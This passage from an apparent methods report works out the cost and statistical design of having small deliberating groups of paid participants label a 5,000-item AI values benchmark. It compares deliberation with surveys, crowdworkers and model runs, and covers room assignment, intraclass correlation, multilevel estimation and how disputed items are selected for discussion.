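Prolific, which recruits paid participants for online studies, requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. According to MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated*, a competitor has the same minimum and recommends $10. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee, added to participants' pay, of about 43% for companies and 33% for universities and nonprofits. An hour at $12 therefore costs a company $17.14. At that rate, the 125,000 hours in the running example cost $2.14 million, or $429 per item.

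That covers only the discussions. At three items per one-hour session, each participant needs six hours and 40 minutes to discuss twenty items, plus 20 minutes for the surveys, for a total of seven paid hours. Each item then uses 35 paid hours, 3⅓ room-hours and an average of five new recruits, since every recruit contributes to twenty items.

Recruiting for a discussion costs more than recruiting for a survey because most people who answer surveys will not join a discussion. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of these to deliberate and kept the others as controls, and 1,545 took part. Excluding the controls' share, each participant required about 7.7 interviews. If each interview lasted 15 minutes at $17.14 an hour, recruiting one person would cost $33. A three-minute screening survey at Prolific's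 minimum pay and academic fee would reduce this to about $4. Recruiting by post costs more. After subtracting gifts of £75 a day, Involve's budget leaves at least £100 per person ($133 at the exchange rate implied by Prolific's prices) for invitations, selection and travel.

Automation saves the most on supervision. The cheaper professional facilitators mentioned earlier charge $1,500 a day, or $188 an hour, so moderating ten rooms would cost $625 per item. If ten staff at $40 an hour watched 200 automated rooms, supervision would cost $2 per room-hour, or $7 per item.

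The remaining inputs are assumptions. In the low case, one reviewer spends half an hour checking an AI-drafted briefing at $50 an hour. In the middle case, two reviewers do the same, and in the high case, experts spend ten hours writing the briefing. Fixed costs are $250,000 in the low case, $500,000 in the middle case and $1 million in the high case. Platform fees hardly matter at this scale. People Powered's *Determine the total cost* says that platforms range from free to thousands of dollars a month, and a platform at $5,000 a month would add $12 per item over a year.

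The low case uses pay of $8 an hour plus the academic fee, and the middle case uses $12 plus the corporate fee. The high case uses about $45, which is what the organisers in Turku paid their participants, and no fee.

The cheaper methods need fewer assumptions. A survey respondent might take 20 seconds per item, with a range from 8.5 seconds (the pace of Polis voters) to a minute. Crowdworkers cost the same per answer if they come from the same panel, but benchmark builders often collect only three labels per item. The table's language model estimates use 100 runs per item. The middle case is 500 tokens (word fragments) per run at $10 per million tokens. The low case is 500 tokens at $1 per million, and the high case is 2,000 tokens at $50 per million, for a model that reasons before answering. These prices are illustrative, not any developer's rates.

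| Cost per item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay and panel fees | $373 | $600 | $1,575 |
| Recruitment | $20 | $165 | $665 |
| Supervision or moderation | $7 | $7 | $625 |
| Briefing | $25 | $50 | $500 |
| Share of fixed costs | $50 | $100 | $200 |
| **Deliberated verdict, 100 people** | **$475** | **$922** | **$3,565** |
| Survey, 100 answers | $2.50 | $9.50 | $29 |
| Crowdworkers, 3 labels | $0.08 | $0.29 | $0.86 |
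| Language model, 100 runs | $0.05 | $0.50 | $10 |

Deliberation on all 5,000 items would cost $2.4 million in the low case, $4.6 million in the middle case and $17.8 million in the high case. The middle estimates for the other methods are $48,000 for the survey, $1,400 for the crowdworkers and $2,500 for the model. As a rough check, 125,000 participant-hours at Involve's rate would cost between $6.9 million and $11.2 million, which falls between the middle and high cases.

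Using professional moderators would raise the middle estimate from $922 to $1,540, so automating moderation saves 40%. Further automation would save little, because pay and recruitment make up 83% of the middle estimate, and cutting the cost of supervision and briefings to zero would lower it by only 6%. Further large savings would have to come from using less of people's time.

None of these cases includes an expert panel. If each three-item agenda had its own one-hour panel, the participants' extra time would cost $571 per item. Speakers' expenses would add another $222 per item, based on Involve's minimum budget of £500. Together they would nearly double the middle estimate. Nesta tested the value of talking to an expert by including a question-and-answer session in half of the 36 workshops described earlier. The session made almost no difference to what people concluded, how much they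 enjoyed the workshop or how worthwhile they found it. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and experts may matter more on technical subjects like fuel taxation. Still, panels are expensive enough that a builder should test them on a sample of items before paying for 1,700.

### The price of equal precision

Three crowdworkers are cheap partly because three answers provide very little information about a population. On an evenly split question, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and the builder would record a consensus that doesn't exist. Collecting 100 labels would cost the same $9.50 as the survey. It could cost more if the work required special skills, because Prolific advises paying above its usual rates for them.

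With 100 answers each, deliberation costs about 97 times as much as a survey. Both have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, before allowing for participants' influence on each other within rooms. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, which would bring the cost per item to $38 for the survey and about $3,240 for deliberation. Pay, recruitment and supervision costs quadruple, while briefing and fixed costs stay the same.

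A hundred runs of a language model give a good estimate of how often it chooses each answer, but even a million runs would not reduce the difference between its answers and the public's. To measure that difference, the builder needs answers from people.

### When a survey is close enough

A survey measures what people think before deliberation, so as an estimate of a deliberated verdict it is off by however much deliberation would have changed opinion. It also has sampling error, and the two combine as

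typical error = √( shift² + sampling error² )

On an evenly split question, the sampling error (one standard error, half the usual margin) is 5 points for 100 people. For the $922 that a deliberated verdict costs, a builder could survey about 9,700 people and reduce it to 0.5 points. The typical errors, in percentage points, would then be:

| Shift from deliberation | Survey of 100 ($9.50) | Survey of 9,700 ($922) | Deliberation by 100 ($922) |
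|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5.4 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 5 points | 7.1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 points | 11.2 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 35 points | 35.4 | 35.0 | 5 |

If deliberation shifts opinion by less than about 5 points, a survey with the same budget estimates the deliberated verdict better than deliberation does. The threshold is somewhat higher if people in a room influence each other's answers.

Actual shifts fall on both sides of that threshold. In the 2023 Meta forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4.1 points in Brazil, 4.6 in Germany and the United States, and 8.8 in Spain. A large survey and 100 deliberators would have come about equally close to the final figure in the first three countries, but the deliberators would have come closer in Spain. The 35-point shift on aid to North Korea is far too large for any survey to make up for.

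The same comparison works for average ratings. In the two-minute discussions of moral scenarios in Buenos Aires, averages moved by 0.2 to 0.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The standard error for 100 people would have been about 0.35 to 0.4, larger than the shift on two of the four scenarios. On the automated platform in Finland, policy opinions moved by an average of 0.8 points. If answers there had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error for 100 people would be 0.3. If the builder is interested only in averages, deliberation therefore looks easier to justify for unfamiliar policies than for short moral dilemmas.

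Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that deliberation doesn't change deserve attention too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. A benchmark builder who values deliberation as a fair procedure may accept that reasoning and pay $922 for a number that a survey would have given for $9.50. A builder who only needs the number would rather save the money, but has to guess in advance which answers deliberation won't change.

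A survey can also make deliberation cheaper. Participants answer every question before they deliberate, so the builder can compare their first answers with those of a larger public sample and adjust their final answers if they started out more favourable. The saving depends on how closely people's first and final answers are correlated. If the correlation is 0.45, roughly what the rank correlations in the Meta forums suggest, then with a $48 survey of another 500 people, 83 deliberators would give the same precision as 100 do without it. That would save about $130 per item in pay, recruitment and supervision, or about $80 after paying for the survey.

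### Costs that budgets often leave out

The middle estimate assumes that everyone who starts finishes. In the 2022 Meta forum, the platform assigned 7,863 people to rooms, but *Beyond Polarization* could analyse only the 6,342 who completed both surveys. At that rate, organisers would need to start with 124 people to get 100 final answers, which adds about $185 per item. People who leave early also increase recruitment costs, since organisers have to replace them for the remaining discussions.

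Some of the time participants put in is unpaid. On Prolific, participants in a study get the same reward however long they take, and the company calculates the hourly rate from the median completion time. If that rate is exactly the minimum, the slower half of participants earn less than the minimum. Live sessions have a fixed length, but people still wait for rooms to fill, fix their microphones and read in advance. If this takes 20 minutes for each one-hour session, pay of $12 an hour falls to $9. Paying for that time would add $190 per item and, together with the cost of unfinished participation, bring the middle estimate to about $1,300.

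Staff and partners also donate time. The Colorado city of Fort Collins budgeted $150,000 for an assembly, but New America reports that private support, help from nonprofits and volunteered staff time brought its value closer to $500,000. In Boulder, in the same state, the largest costs include childcare, translation, transport and $1,000 for each participant. Citizens in Power's *Citizens' Jury and Citizens' Assembly cost calculator* has separate lines for evaluation, interpretation, technical support, the organiser's own staff and unexpected costs, all easy to forget in a first budget.

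Translation becomes a large expense when every item needs its own briefing. At 10 cents a word, translating a 300-word briefing into 18 more languages, to match the 2022 forum's 19, costs $540 per item. Machine translation would be much cheaper, though someone would still have to check that each argument was as persuasive as in the original.

A builder who wants a separate verdict for each country would spend far more on samples than on translation. Chang and colleagues treat their four countries as four independent deliberations. At the middle rates, pay, recruitment and supervision for 100 people per item in each of the 2022 forum's 32 countries would cost nearly $25,000 per item, or about $124 million for the benchmark. A single verdict for all 32 countries would avoid this expense but hide differences between them.

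Verdicts go out of date, especially on technology. In October 2023, about 60% of participants in the second Meta forum had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Those who hadn't were generally more cautious and much less willing to let chatbots say offensive things. The gap narrowed during deliberation, but as more people use chatbots, a new group might start from a different position and reach a different verdict. Replacing a fifth of the 5,000 items each year would cost about $820,000 at the middle rates, plus some organising costs. It would be cheaper to survey 100 new people on every item each year, for $48,000, and deliberate again only where initial answers had clearly changed. This would miss items on which people start from the same position but now find different arguments convincing.

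## Dividing thousands of items among many small groups

In the running example, each person discusses at most twenty of the 5,000 items, but different people discuss different items, so the participants together cover the whole benchmark. This technique is known in educational testing as matrix sampling. For example, an education ministry can measure how well a country's pupils do mathematics by writing several hundred questions and giving each pupil a few dozen, so that thousands of pupils together cover the whole curriculum.

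The technique also works for moral questions. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* describes a survey in which 215 people judged 27 moral opinions in random batches of nine. The average person judged 12.3 opinions, so each opinion got an average of 215 × 12.3 ÷ 27 ≈ 98 judgments. In the running example, 25,000 people each answer twenty of the 5,000 items, so each item gets an average of 25,000 × 20 ÷ 5,000 = 100 answers.

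A survey can draw a separate selection of questions for every respondent, but ten people in a room must discuss the same questions. The benchmark builder therefore assigns items to rooms rather than to individuals, and what happens in a room affects all ten people's answers.

### Which room gets which items

If every room had its own items, a builder could not tell a room that says yes to everything from a room that happened to get three popular proposals. Rooms therefore need to overlap. A balanced incomplete block design does this evenly: each room gets only some of the items, but every pair of items meets in the same number of rooms. Here is one for seven items, A to G:

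| Room | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D |
| 2 | B | C | E |
| 3 | C | D | F |
| 4 | D | E | G |
| 5 | E | F | A |
| 6 | F | G | B |
| 7 | G | A | C |

Three rooms discuss each item, every pair of items appears together in exactly one room, and any two rooms share exactly one item. Each item is discussed first in one room, second in another and third in the other, so none is always left for the end of the session. If room 1 is more favourable to A, B and D than the other rooms that discussed them, the builder can see that room 1 leans towards yes.

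Full balance is impossible with 5,000 items, because an item discussed in ten rooms, each with two other items, can share a room with at most 20 of the other 4,999. But the builder only needs a chain of shared items linking any room to any other, which random assignment will almost certainly produce. The order of items within each room can still rotate as in the table.

### Why a hundred answers count as fifty-three

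People in one room hear the same arguments and the same fluent speaker, so their final answers resemble each other more than those of ten strangers would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in answers to an item that is due to which room people sat in. With m people in each room, the variance of the average answer grows by a factor called the design effect:

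design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so the builder loses no precision. If ρ is 1, everyone in a room gives the same answer, and a room of ten provides only as much information as one person. With ten rooms of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 100 answers provide as much information as 100 ÷ 1.9, or about 53, independent ones. On an evenly split item, the standard error rises from 5 percentage points to 5 × √1.9 = 6.9, and the 95% margin rises from about 10 points to 13.5.

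| ρ | Ten rooms of ten: effective answers | Standard error | Twenty rooms of five: effective answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 points | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 0.02 | 85 | 5.4 | 93 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 6.9 | 71 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 8.4 | 56 | 6.7 |

Making rooms bigger barely improves precision. If ρ stayed at 0.1, ten rooms of a thousand people each would still leave a standard error of 5 points, because there would still be only ten conversations. Twenty rooms of five take as many participant-hours as ten rooms of ten and give a more precise result if ρ stays the same. But ρ might be higher in smaller rooms, since one persuasive person has more influence over four listeners than over nine. Smaller rooms also contain fewer views, and Gelauff and colleagues consider 8 to 15 people ideal for the Stanford platform.

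### How alike a room's answers become

Published values of ρ for private opinions after deliberation are hard to find, so a builder has to work out a plausible range. When software assigns participants to rooms at random, ρ should be close to zero before anyone speaks. If the standard deviation of answers within rooms then falls by 5% while the spread across all participants stays the same, ρ rises to 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1. Even this slight convergence reduces the effective sample size by nearly half.

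The student event analysed in *Beyond Polarization* gives a low estimate of ρ. A room whose statements were half a point more supportive moved 0.8 points further towards the proposal on the ten-point scale. If statements in half of the rooms had been half a point more supportive than in the other half, the 0.8-point difference would add 0.16 to the variance. With a standard deviation of 3 among individuals, the total variance is about 9, so ρ would be about 0.02. The estimate is low because it leaves out any influence of the room that the tone of its statements does not capture.

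Other experiments suggest stronger convergence. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups is facilitated by interbrain synchrony* reports that private ratings of moral dilemmas became much more alike within groups after discussion, a large effect by the usual conventions. In the two-minute moral discussions in Buenos Aires, Navajas and colleagues found that members' influence on each other depended on whether the group agreed on a joint rating. In groups that agreed, each extra point in the initial rating of the member at one extreme was associated with an extra third of a point in the final private rating of the member at the other. In groups that failed to agree, there was almost no such association. Groups that agree may be more open to influence to begin with, but the result is some reason for benchmark builders not to ask groups for a consensus.

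*Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) compared three ways of running a discussion in Geneva about political rights for foreigners. The group had the most influence, and opinions changed most, when people did not have to take a position at the outset. However, the discussion in that condition was poor and participants learned nothing measurable. Asking for positions first may therefore lower ρ, but fewer people may change their minds.

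The highest estimate comes from factual questions. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 5,180 people at an earlier event in Buenos Aires. Participants first estimated eight quantities on their own, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again in private. Answers moved closer together within groups, but the averages of different groups moved further apart.

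The researchers then averaged these final answers, either across people who all came from different groups or across equally many people from complete groups. The first kind of average had 26% less error. If all the error had been random, this would imply a design effect of 1 ÷ 0.74², or 1.8, and a ρ of about 0.2 for groups of five. Part of the error was a bias that everyone shared, which no sampling method removes, so the true values were probably higher. But these groups had to settle on one number. For rooms that do not, a ρ of 0.1 seems reasonable for planning, and a pilot with ten rooms on each of 200 items would measure it.

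### When four groups beat a crowd

The experiment is better known for finding that the average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of the first answers of 1,400 individuals. The chance to revise an answer can't explain this, because on the four questions that groups had not discussed, averaging the revised answers reduced the error by less than 3%. The researchers also tried seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, but none reproduced the groups' accuracy. When they repeated the procedure with 100 students in a laboratory, the average of four group answers was again more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers from the auditorium.

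If this held for values, a builder could replace 100 people per item with four groups of five and save 80% of the participant-hours. However, the researchers limit their claim to general knowledge, where anyone can check the answer to a question such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The crowd's first answers were biased, and adding more of them did not remove the bias, but discussion brought people closer to the truth. Even for general knowledge, the benefit may depend on how strong the initial bias is, according to later work cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

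With moral questions, people can't check whether discussion has improved the answer, because a utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism would disagree about which answer is better. Experiments have also found shifts in both directions. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the share of utilitarian judgments, which accept harming someone to save a larger number, was 53% when people answered by intuition, 44% when they reflected alone and 37% after group discussion. Adults in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* also chose the utilitarian option less often in groups, whereas about as many adolescents switched to it as away from it. Yet other groups of four or five have reached joint verdicts that were more utilitarian than their members' private ones.

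A weaker version of the claim can still be tested. If the target is the average rating that a huge number of groups would reach after discussing the item, four groups might come closer to it than a large survey of people who had not discussed the item. The two-minute moral discussions, which followed almost the same procedure as the factual experiment, suggest otherwise. Final ratings had standard deviations of 3.4 to 4.2 points, so the average of four groups of three would have had a standard error of at least 1.0 to 1.2 points. Discussion moved the overall averages by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, so on all four scenarios a large survey would have been closer to the target than four groups typically are.

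Four rooms would be more accurate than a survey on questions where deliberation changes opinion a lot. With ten people in each room and a ρ of 0.1, the standard error on an evenly split item is 11 percentage points, so four rooms would typically be more accurate than a survey of any size if deliberation shifted opinion by more than 11 points.

Spreading people over many separate conversations also helps with value questions, because the advantage depends only on how answers vary, not on whether they are true. But a builder should average people's private answers, not the groups' joint ratings. About a quarter of the moral discussions ended without a joint rating, more often when members had started far apart, so an average of joint ratings would leave out many of the most divided groups. The member in the middle also had the most weight in the joint ratings. In a group that starts at 0, 9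 and 10, that member is at 9, while the average is 6.3.

### Separating the item from the room

Suppose eight of ten people in a room end up supporting a proposal. Statisticians would describe each answer as a sum of effects:

answer = overall average + item + room + room-on-this-item + person + noise

The item effect is the verdict the benchmark builder wants. The room effect is a room's general lean across everything it discusses. The room-on-this-item effect comes from what happened in one discussion, such as someone telling a moving story about a cousin. The person effect reflects some people's tendency to agree with most proposals, and noise is the part of an answer that would change if the survey came an hour later.

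If only one room discusses each item, no analysis can separate the effect of the item from the effect of that particular room discussing it. This is true however the items are divided among rooms. Each item therefore needs at least two rooms. Two rooms give a poor estimate for any one item, but 5,000 pairs would give a very precise estimate of how much rooms typically differ.

A multilevel model estimates all these effects together. It assumes that the room effects come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's width, rather than calculating each room's effect independently. *Beyond Polarization* left out room effects because each room had discussed only three or five proposals, too few to support 116 separate estimates. A multilevel model could have included them with one extra parameter. For yes-or-no answers, the model uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the percentage,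 but the reasoning is the same.

Items can have a common distribution too, which is how the model borrows strength from related ones. Its estimate for an item is a compromise between the item's own result and the average for its topic:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × topic average

w = V ÷ (V + standard error²)

V is the variance of the true verdicts within the topic. Suppose proposals about privacy average 60% support, and their true verdicts have a standard deviation of 8 points, so V is 64. Ten rooms discuss one proposal, and 74% of their members support it, with a standard error of 6.9 points. Then w is 64 ÷ (64 + 47.6) = 0.57, and the estimate is 68%, with a typical error of 5.2 points instead of 6.9.

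With only three rooms, the standard error would be 12.6 points, but borrowing reduces the typical error to 6.8, about the same as ten rooms without it. However, w falls to 0.29, so most of the estimate comes from other items. If true support for one unusual privacy proposal were 90%, the adjusted estimate would average 69%, and a language model that correctly recognised the exception would lose points. Borrowing therefore suits a score averaged over many items better than a claim about any one item, and builders should publish each item's own result beside the adjusted one.

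The method also depends on which items count as related. A topic label such as "health" may group questions that have little in common. Builders could instead group items by the moral arguments that bear on them. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports that people who disagreed about an opinion still largely agreed on which moral arguments applied to it. Americans on opposite sides scored 0.82 on an index of agreement, when perfect agreement would have scored about 0.85 because of sampling error. In Britain the figures were 0.73 and 0.78. Neither side would therefore have much reason to call the grouping biased.

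### Order, fatigue and spillover

A group's discussion of one item may change its answers to the next. The New Haven poll described earlier gives some reassurance. Discussing the airport hardly affected opinions on tax sharing, and groups that discussed tax sharing second changed their opinions on it about as much as those that discussed it first. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, too, discussing four questions hardly improved answers to the other four.

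Those subjects were unrelated, and spillover is more likely when a discussion changes a general attitude that affects many answers. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) found that participants in a three-day poll before the 2009 European elections changed their views on immigration and climate change, as well as on the European Union itself. Someone who comes to trust the EU more may then answer a question about farm subsidies differently, even if nobody has mentioned farms.

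A builder can measure spillover by having five of an item's ten rooms discuss a related item first and the other five an unrelated one. For a single item, the difference between the two sets of rooms would have a standard error of about 14 points. Averaging over 200 items would reduce that to about 1 point, as long as the builder had recorded in advance which way each related item was likely to shift the results.

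Fatigue is harder to deal with. Rotating the order spreads it evenly over the items, which makes the comparison between them fair but doesn't make anyone less tired. In the survey of 27 moral opinions, people could stop after one batch of nine, and since the average was 12.3 opinions, at least 63% must have done so. They were judging alone and could leave when they liked, while participants in the running example would attend seven sessions.

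### What nobody sees as a whole

A participant with twenty unrelated items reads twenty short briefings, each of little help with the next, whereas members of a citizens' assembly may read 200 pages about one issue. If each briefing is 300 words long and participants read 200 words a minute, the reading takes half an hour per person. For the whole benchmark it takes 12,500 hours, a tenth as long as the discussions.

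Reshuffling groups between sessions also gives members less time together. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues examined 19 deliberative forums and found that group building, in which members first establish how they want to deliberate, improved reasoning the most, especially on complex issues. Ten strangers who meet for an hour have little time for that. Keeping the same ten people together for all seven sessions would help, but a domineering member would then affect the same nine people on twenty items instead of three. It may be best to keep a group together for one topic and then reshuffle it.

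Even with better scheduling, nobody weighs the items against each other. One group may decide that a chatbot should never give teenagers certain advice, another that it should never ask users their age, and a third that it should answer adults' questions fully. Each decision is reasonable, but a developer would struggle to follow all three. A single assembly considering all three questions would notice the conflict and have to resolve it.

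The data also can't show how many people hold all three views. There are about 12.5 million possible pairs among 5,000 items, and 25,000 people answering twenty items each cover 4.75 million pairs, counting repeats. On average, then, 0.4 people answered both items in a pair. A benchmark built this way can show whether a model agrees with the public on each item, but not whether the model's answers fit together as one person's would.

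### One discussion for several items

Grouping related items under one proposal restores some of the overview, and online events make it practical to give each topic its own session. Gelauff and colleagues note that organisers of in-person polls often had to fill a whole weekend with several topics to justify the travel, whereas an online event can cover one topic in two hours, including an expert panel. A group could then read one briefing, discuss the general proposal, and spend its last minutes on the cases where it is hardest to accept.

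With five items per proposal, the builder could hold thirty rooms instead of ten on each of the 1,000 proposals and still use 75,000 participant-hours, 60% of the full plan's total. If ρ is 0.1, the standard error would fall from 6.9 points to 4.0.

But the same rooms would discuss all five items, so a persuasive speaker could distort all of them at once. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect for an average over the five would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and they would carry as much information as about 1.7 independent items. A benchmark of 5,000 such items would be less precise than its size suggests, so builders should calculate the uncertainty of a model's score from the 1,000 proposals rather than the 5,000 items.

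They would also have to check that people who discussed the general proposal answer a specific item the same way they would after discussing that item. Having ten additional rooms discuss each of 100 items directly would take 2,500 participant-hours. If the two sets of answers differed by more than chance and the normal variation between rooms could explain, items of that kind would need their own discussions.

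## Choosing which items to deliberate

Grouping related items reduces the number of discussions, but many of those that remain may barely change anyone's answer. A two-stage scheme is meant to avoid holding these. People first answer every item alone in a short survey, which takes about 2,800 hours for the whole benchmark at 100 answers per item and 20 seconds per answer. Groups of people then discuss only the items where discussion seems likely to matter, usually those where the first answers differ.

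### Measuring disagreement

A common measure for yes-or-no items is entropy. If a share p of people says yes, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 at an even split. Another is the variance, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25. Both put yes-or-no items in the same order, so either will do for choosing among them.

Variance suits ordered rating scales better than entropy does, because it reflects how far apart the answers are. If half the respondents choose 3 on a five-point scale and half choose 4, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as if half had chosen 1 and half 5. The variance is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second.

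Neither measure is reliable with only a few answers per item. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, two annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 cases, or 27%. Two randomly chosen people would disagree just as often if the wider public split 84 to 16 on every case, so the 27% doesn't mean that a quarter of the cases are controversial.

### What a split vote can mean

Suppose two items each get 50% yes and 50% no:

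1. "A chatbot should not refuse to help with someone's private messages."
2. "A chatbot should tell parents if their 15-year-old asks it about contraception."

| Cause of the split | First item | Second item | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | "Help with" could mean answering one's own messages or reading a partner's | "Tell" could mean always, or only when parents ask | Rewrite the item |
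| Carelessness | Some people overlook "not" | Some people click without reading | Attention checks, or asking again |
| Missing facts | Whether the other person has agreed | Whether teenagers would stop asking | Add to the briefing |
| Conflict of values | Little, once the wording is clear | A teenager's privacy against parents' responsibility | Group discussion |

Participants in ten rooms could spend a total of 25 participant-hours on the first item and learn only that people had read it in two ways. The second is a contested item, meaning people disagree for reasons other than error or unclear wording. Discussion may not lead them to agree, but they can at least weigh each other's reasons.

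A single vote per person can't separate these causes. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people to mark the range of ratings they would accept. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges, and disagreement is the overlap expected from random placement minus the actual overlap. Suppose two people mark 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ambiguity is 0.6. Each range covers 83% of the other, compared with 60% expected by chance, so disagreement is 0.60 − 0.83 = −0.23. If they mark 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9, ambiguity is only 0.1, but disagreement rises to 0.1 because the ranges don't overlap.

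The researchers tested one remedy for ambiguity and one for disagreement on 50 Wikipedia comments that people rated for toxicity. Showing raters the preceding comment reduced ambiguity by 26% in the most ambiguous tenth. To reduce disagreement, small groups discussed disputed comments and wrote guidelines, which were given to new raters. This reduced disagreement by 11% in the most disputed tenth, but had no significant effect across all the comments. Items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when rated again, even without a remedy. But the remedy meant for the other problem produced no significant drop, which suggests that matching the remedy to the cause did help.

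Disagreement caused by carelessness is easier to deal with. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators first compared their labels with the others' choices and corrected their own mistakes. They then sorted the remaining disagreements by cause.

### When annotators argued over disputed labels

Three older experiments tested what happens when people argue about items they disagree on. All used paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who mostly answered questions that had a right answer. In a typical question, workers judged whether a sentence implies that a person lived in a certain place, following official rules that many of them found confusing.

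In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had some workers write down the reasons for their answers. Workers who gave the opposite answer read those reasons and could reconsider. On 20 difficult sentences, the final answers were 84% correct, compared with 64% for the best way of combining independent answers on the same budget. The 84% figure depends on keeping only workers who wrote relatively complex arguments. The typical worker needed 25 minutes instead of 15, an extra 30 seconds per sentence.

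Persuasion did not always make answers more accurate. In an early version, bad arguments led almost as many people away from the right answer as good arguments led to it. Arguments written by the researchers changed 46% of answers, compared with 20% for workers' arguments, but the changes were not significantly more likely to be correct. Value questions have no answer key, so this problem could not be detected in the same way.

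In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired workers who disagreed and had them discuss the question in a live text chat. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when workers only read one opposing argument. In a word game with up to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, though only 12 people took part. A chat about a sentence took 225 seconds of worker time on average, while reading an argument and reconsidering took 14 seconds. The researchers recommend reserving such time-consuming methods for the hardest tasks.

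Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, added a more subjective task, deciding whether product reviews were sarcastic. Average entropy was 0.85 for sarcasm and 0.61 for the sentences about places, equivalent to splits of about 72–28 and 85–15. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed the disputed cases by text. About half the time, everyone ended up on the majority's side. The other groups either failed to agree or came round to the dissenter's view. If every member attributed a dispute to personal taste, the estimated odds of resolving it were almost 90% lower than if nobody did. Workers spent about an hour on ten cases, spread over four hours, and 22% dropped out before finishing.

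Newer studies of subjective labels suggest that discussion often works by settling definitions. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), two researchers labelled 300 sentences from peer reviews. Discussion raised their agreement from 0.60 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among other things, they discussed a rule that certain words count as assertive, not toxic, if removing them would weaken the criticism. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), discussion helped annotators of anti-autistic language understand each other's labels better, and they proposed a simpler set of labels. A benchmark builder could get much of this benefit by running a small pilot and rewriting the item.

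*Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the discussion partners with a language model that questioned each annotator's reasoning. Accuracy on the sentences about places was 65%, compared with 49% in the 2018 groups, but accuracy on sarcasm did not differ. The studies were seven years apart and used different workers, so the model may not explain the whole gain.

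The closest evidence on moral questions comes from a study without discussion. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, without any reasons. In that group, people changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group. They were more likely to do so when more Reddit users disagreed with them. This is another reason not to show the survey results to people in the deliberation rooms.

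### Checking items that people agree on

People may agree about something only because nobody has given them a reason to doubt it. In the London poll mentioned at the start, support for disclosing officials' contacts with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. A share of 89% has an entropy of only 0.5, so a benchmark builder who selected only the most divided items for deliberation would probably have treated the answer as settled.

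Benchmark builders often accept responses without review when annotators agree. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of reasoning by language models, had an extra annotator review the 32% of responses with a disagreement or inconsistency, and added the other 1,775 to the data without review. Skipping review is reasonable when annotators apply a fixed standard, but riskier when they give opinions they have hardly thought about.

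A random audit can measure the risk. For *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, senior reviewers rechecked a random 5% of the annotated or modified examples each week without knowing who had annotated them, and used the results to estimate how many errors remained.

In the running example, suppose the survey identifies 500 contested items. The builder adds 100 items drawn at random from the other 4,500, and ten rooms discuss each of the 600. This takes 600 × 25 = 15,000 participant-hours instead of 125,000.

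If none of the 100 audited items shifts, the share of the 4,500 that would shift is probably below 3%. If 3% would shift, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Even so, 3% of 4,500 is 135 items. If 5 of the 100 shifted, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 11%, or roughly 75 to 510 items.

The builder has to decide beforehand how large a shift must be to count. On an item with 90% support, the standard error is 3 points for the survey and about 4 for ten rooms with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. Chance alone would produce a gap between the two of 10 points or more on about 5 of 100 items. A 15-point threshold would give about one false alarm in 300 items and would still detect a fall as large as London's about 98% of the time. Smaller shifts could go unnoticed, so the 3% limit applies only to large ones.

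Comparing each person's answers before and after discussion would reduce the noise, but it would again require a control group.

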